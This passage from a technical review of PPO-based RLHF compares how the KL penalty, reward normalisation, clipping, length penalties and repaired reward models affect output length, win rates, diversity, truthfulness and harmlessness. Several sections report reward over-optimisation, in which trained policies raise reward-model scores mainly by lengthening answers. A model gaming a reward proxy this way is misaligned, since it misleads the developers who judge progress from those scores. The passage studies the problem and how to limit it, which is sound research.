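Reward scaling here means normalising scores with running statistics. On WebGPT, it produced nearly the same length and reward as tripling the KL coefficient (rewards of −0.05 and −0.06, respectively). It may therefore have worked only by strengthening the KL penalty relative to the reward, which would happen if the standard deviation was above 1. The table has only one setting of each device, so it cannot show whether any of them improved the trade-off.

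Singhal and colleagues separated the effect of length by sorting responses into bands of 20 tokens and measuring how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, standard PPO raised the reward by 0.82, but only about 2 per cent of that gain came from better scores at the same length. The share was 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack. With the higher KL coefficient, the shares were 15, 19 and 57 per cent respectively. The stronger penalty reduced the total gain but did not consistently change the share that came from better scores at the same length.

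Another experiment used a formula that depended only on response length in place of the reward model. The table shows win rates against the starting model.

| Reward | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length only, with KL penalty | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length only, without KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |

A reward with no information about quality did about as well as a learned one, which casts doubt on the reward models and on win rates as a measure of progress. The experiment also provides some of the best evidence that a KL penalty can improve a model. On RLCD, the penalty raised the win rate by 13 points even though it cut the average length from 163 tokens to 98, and a bias towards long answers would have counted against the shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive padding increases KL more than useful detail does,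 so the penalty encourages the model to reach the target length with useful detail.

Repairs to the reward model had larger but less predictable effects than changes to PPO. On Stack, training the reward model on length-balanced pairs produced a policy whose outputs averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and which beat standard PPO 57 per cent of the time. With the same balancing, the policy beat standard PPO 44 per cent of the time on RLCD, and the reward model performed little better than chance on WebGPT.

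Length is only one of the features a policy can exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), correcting for length changed the curve of win rate against KL but did not stop over-optimisation. That study used methods that train directly on preferences, without PPO.

### Diversity

A win rate compares one response per prompt, so it cannot detect a policy that has started giving the same answer every time it sees a prompt. The KL coefficient has a consistent effect on this diversity. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.075 increased the average of four diversity measures and lowered the reward model's score. Sampling at a higher temperature during training had a smaller effect. The paper's curiosity-driven method increased diversity at both coefficients without lowering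 the score, so it improved the trade-off between the two, whereas raising $\beta$ only exchanged score for diversity.

Other algorithms show the same pattern. *SuperHF* (2023), which replaces PPO with repeated supervised training, reached its highest rewards without a KL penalty, but its responses became very similar to one another. With a KL coefficient of 0.35, they stayed almost as varied as the original model's, and the reward was slightly lower. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity declined continuously without a KL penalty. The penalty preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy, and it helped only if the starting model was already reasonably capable.

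*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that responses converge even under careful tuning because maximising the average reward encourages convergence. For example, suppose two correct answers each earn 1, everything else earns 0, and the policy gives the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.2. A policy-gradient step raises an answer's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage. This product is 0.12 for the common answer and 0.04 for the rare one, so the step widens the gap between them even though they earn the same reward.

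A KL penalty counteracts this loss of randomness, because the ideal policy under the penalty keeps equally good answers in the same proportions as the reference model. Whitening and ratio clipping add no term that does this. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) likewise argues that the loss does not depend on any particular algorithm or implementation trick, though it cites other work that attributes part of the loss to PPO's clipping.

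Reinforcement learning can raise or lower output diversity depending on the starting model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two families of models that went through the same three stages with the same reinforcement learning method. Reinforcement learning increased the variety of meaning on most tasks in one family and reduced it in the other. The researchers attribute this difference to the first family having already lost most of its diversity in earlier training. A third family, which skipped those earlier stages, kept at least 71 per cent of the base model's diversity on every measure, with a median of 94 per cent. An ablation should therefore measure diversity just before PPO as well as after it.

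### Retained abilities, truthfulness and safety

Stabilising devices seem to have little effect on abilities that PPO doesn't train. In the *ODIN* study, models near the upper edge stayed within a point of Vicuna-7B on tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. They improved slightly on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Vicuna-7B scored 32.7, while PPO at an average length of 230 tokens scored 33.9 with the ordinary reward model and 34.6 with the repaired one. The researchers write that the repaired reward model did better at every length, but at 260 tokens the ordinary one was ahead on both knowledge and reasoning.

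These gains are small compared with the effect of the preference data. Ivison and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with PPO on five datasets. Its truthfulness score started at 56.6 and ended between 54.2 and 71.5, depending on the dataset. Its safety score started at 91.8 and ended between 79.4 and 92.8, with the lowest result from preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a public website where volunteers compare models. A test that changes both the data and a device will therefore provide little evidence about the device's effect. InstructGPT's coefficient test also showed that the KL penalty is a poor way to recover lost abilities.

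The most recent evidence on safety behaviour comes from Miao and colleagues, who trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared their own method with plain PPO, PPO with a KL penalty and PPO with a length penalty on prompts that test harmlessness, using GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons their method won minus the percentage it lost, so a lower number means a better result for the method it was compared with.

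| Opponent | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58 | 49 | 39 | 63 |
| Plain PPO | 68 | 61 | 47 | 68 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 25 | 35 | 2 | 23 |
| PPO with length penalty | 34 | 14 | 21 | 36 |

Plain PPO did worse than the starting model on all four, while PPO with the KL penalty did better. The comparison is indirect, since these models were not tested against each other, and it does not match them for length or KL, but the direction is the same every time. Miao and colleagues also tracked win rates during training on general prompts. Plain PPO's win rate fell sharply late in the run, and the length penalty made the fall smaller. The KL penalty prevented the fall but limited the improvement, which again resembles early stopping.

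None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here uses a larger current model to repeat Gao and colleagues' test of the KL penalty, so the estimates in the following table come mostly from models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

### Measured effects by device

| Device | Behaviour measured | Size of effect | Setting | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty | True reward at a given KL | None measurable | Gao and colleagues, 1.2B policy | Moderate: clear result, but one set-up |
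| Stronger KL penalty | Length and win rate | 230 to 120 tokens, with a 45% win rate against standard PPO | Singhal and colleagues, WebGPT | Moderate: length fell much less on Stack and not at all on RLCD |
| Stronger KL penalty | Diversity | Higher, with a lower score | *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.075 | Fairly high for the direction, low for the size |
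| KL penalty instead of none | Harmlessness | 26 to 45 points closer to a shared opponent | Miao and colleagues, four 7B–8B models | Moderate: consistent but indirect |
| Choice of KL estimator and placement | Accuracy on mathematics and science | 4% to 19% higher, relative | Shah and colleagues, 7B and 8B models without a critic | Moderate: equal $\beta$, not equal KL |
| Adaptive controller or KL annealing | Final quality | No controlled comparison | None | None |
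| Score normalisation | Length and win rate | 230 to 128 tokens, with a 49% win rate against standard PPO | Singhal and colleagues, WebGPT | Low: may only have changed the effective $\beta$ |
| Reward clipping | Win score near the starting length | Higher with a well-chosen limit | *ODIN*, 7B model | Moderate: needs tuning |
| Reward whitening | Length and quality | Shorter summaries, similar quality at equal length | Hugging Face, 1B–6.9B models | Low: the equal-length plot covers one seed |
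| Advantage whitening | Final quality | No isolated measurement in RLHF | None | None |
| Smaller ratio clip range | Win score at equal length | About 2.5 points | *ODIN*, without reward clipping | Low: within the noise of one evaluation |
| Fresher samples | Win score and benchmark average | 0.6 points on the benchmark average | *ODIN* and Ivison and colleagues, 7B and 13B models | Moderate: two studies agree |
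| Length penalty | Win score at equal length | Some gain in one study, failed training on two of three datasets in another | *ODIN* and Singhal and colleagues | Low: conflicting results |
| Repaired reward model | Quality at equal or shorter length | Higher win score from 210 tokens up, and a 57% win rate with 148-token answers on Stack | *ODIN* and Singhal and colleagues | Moderate to high: largest gains, but not on every dataset |
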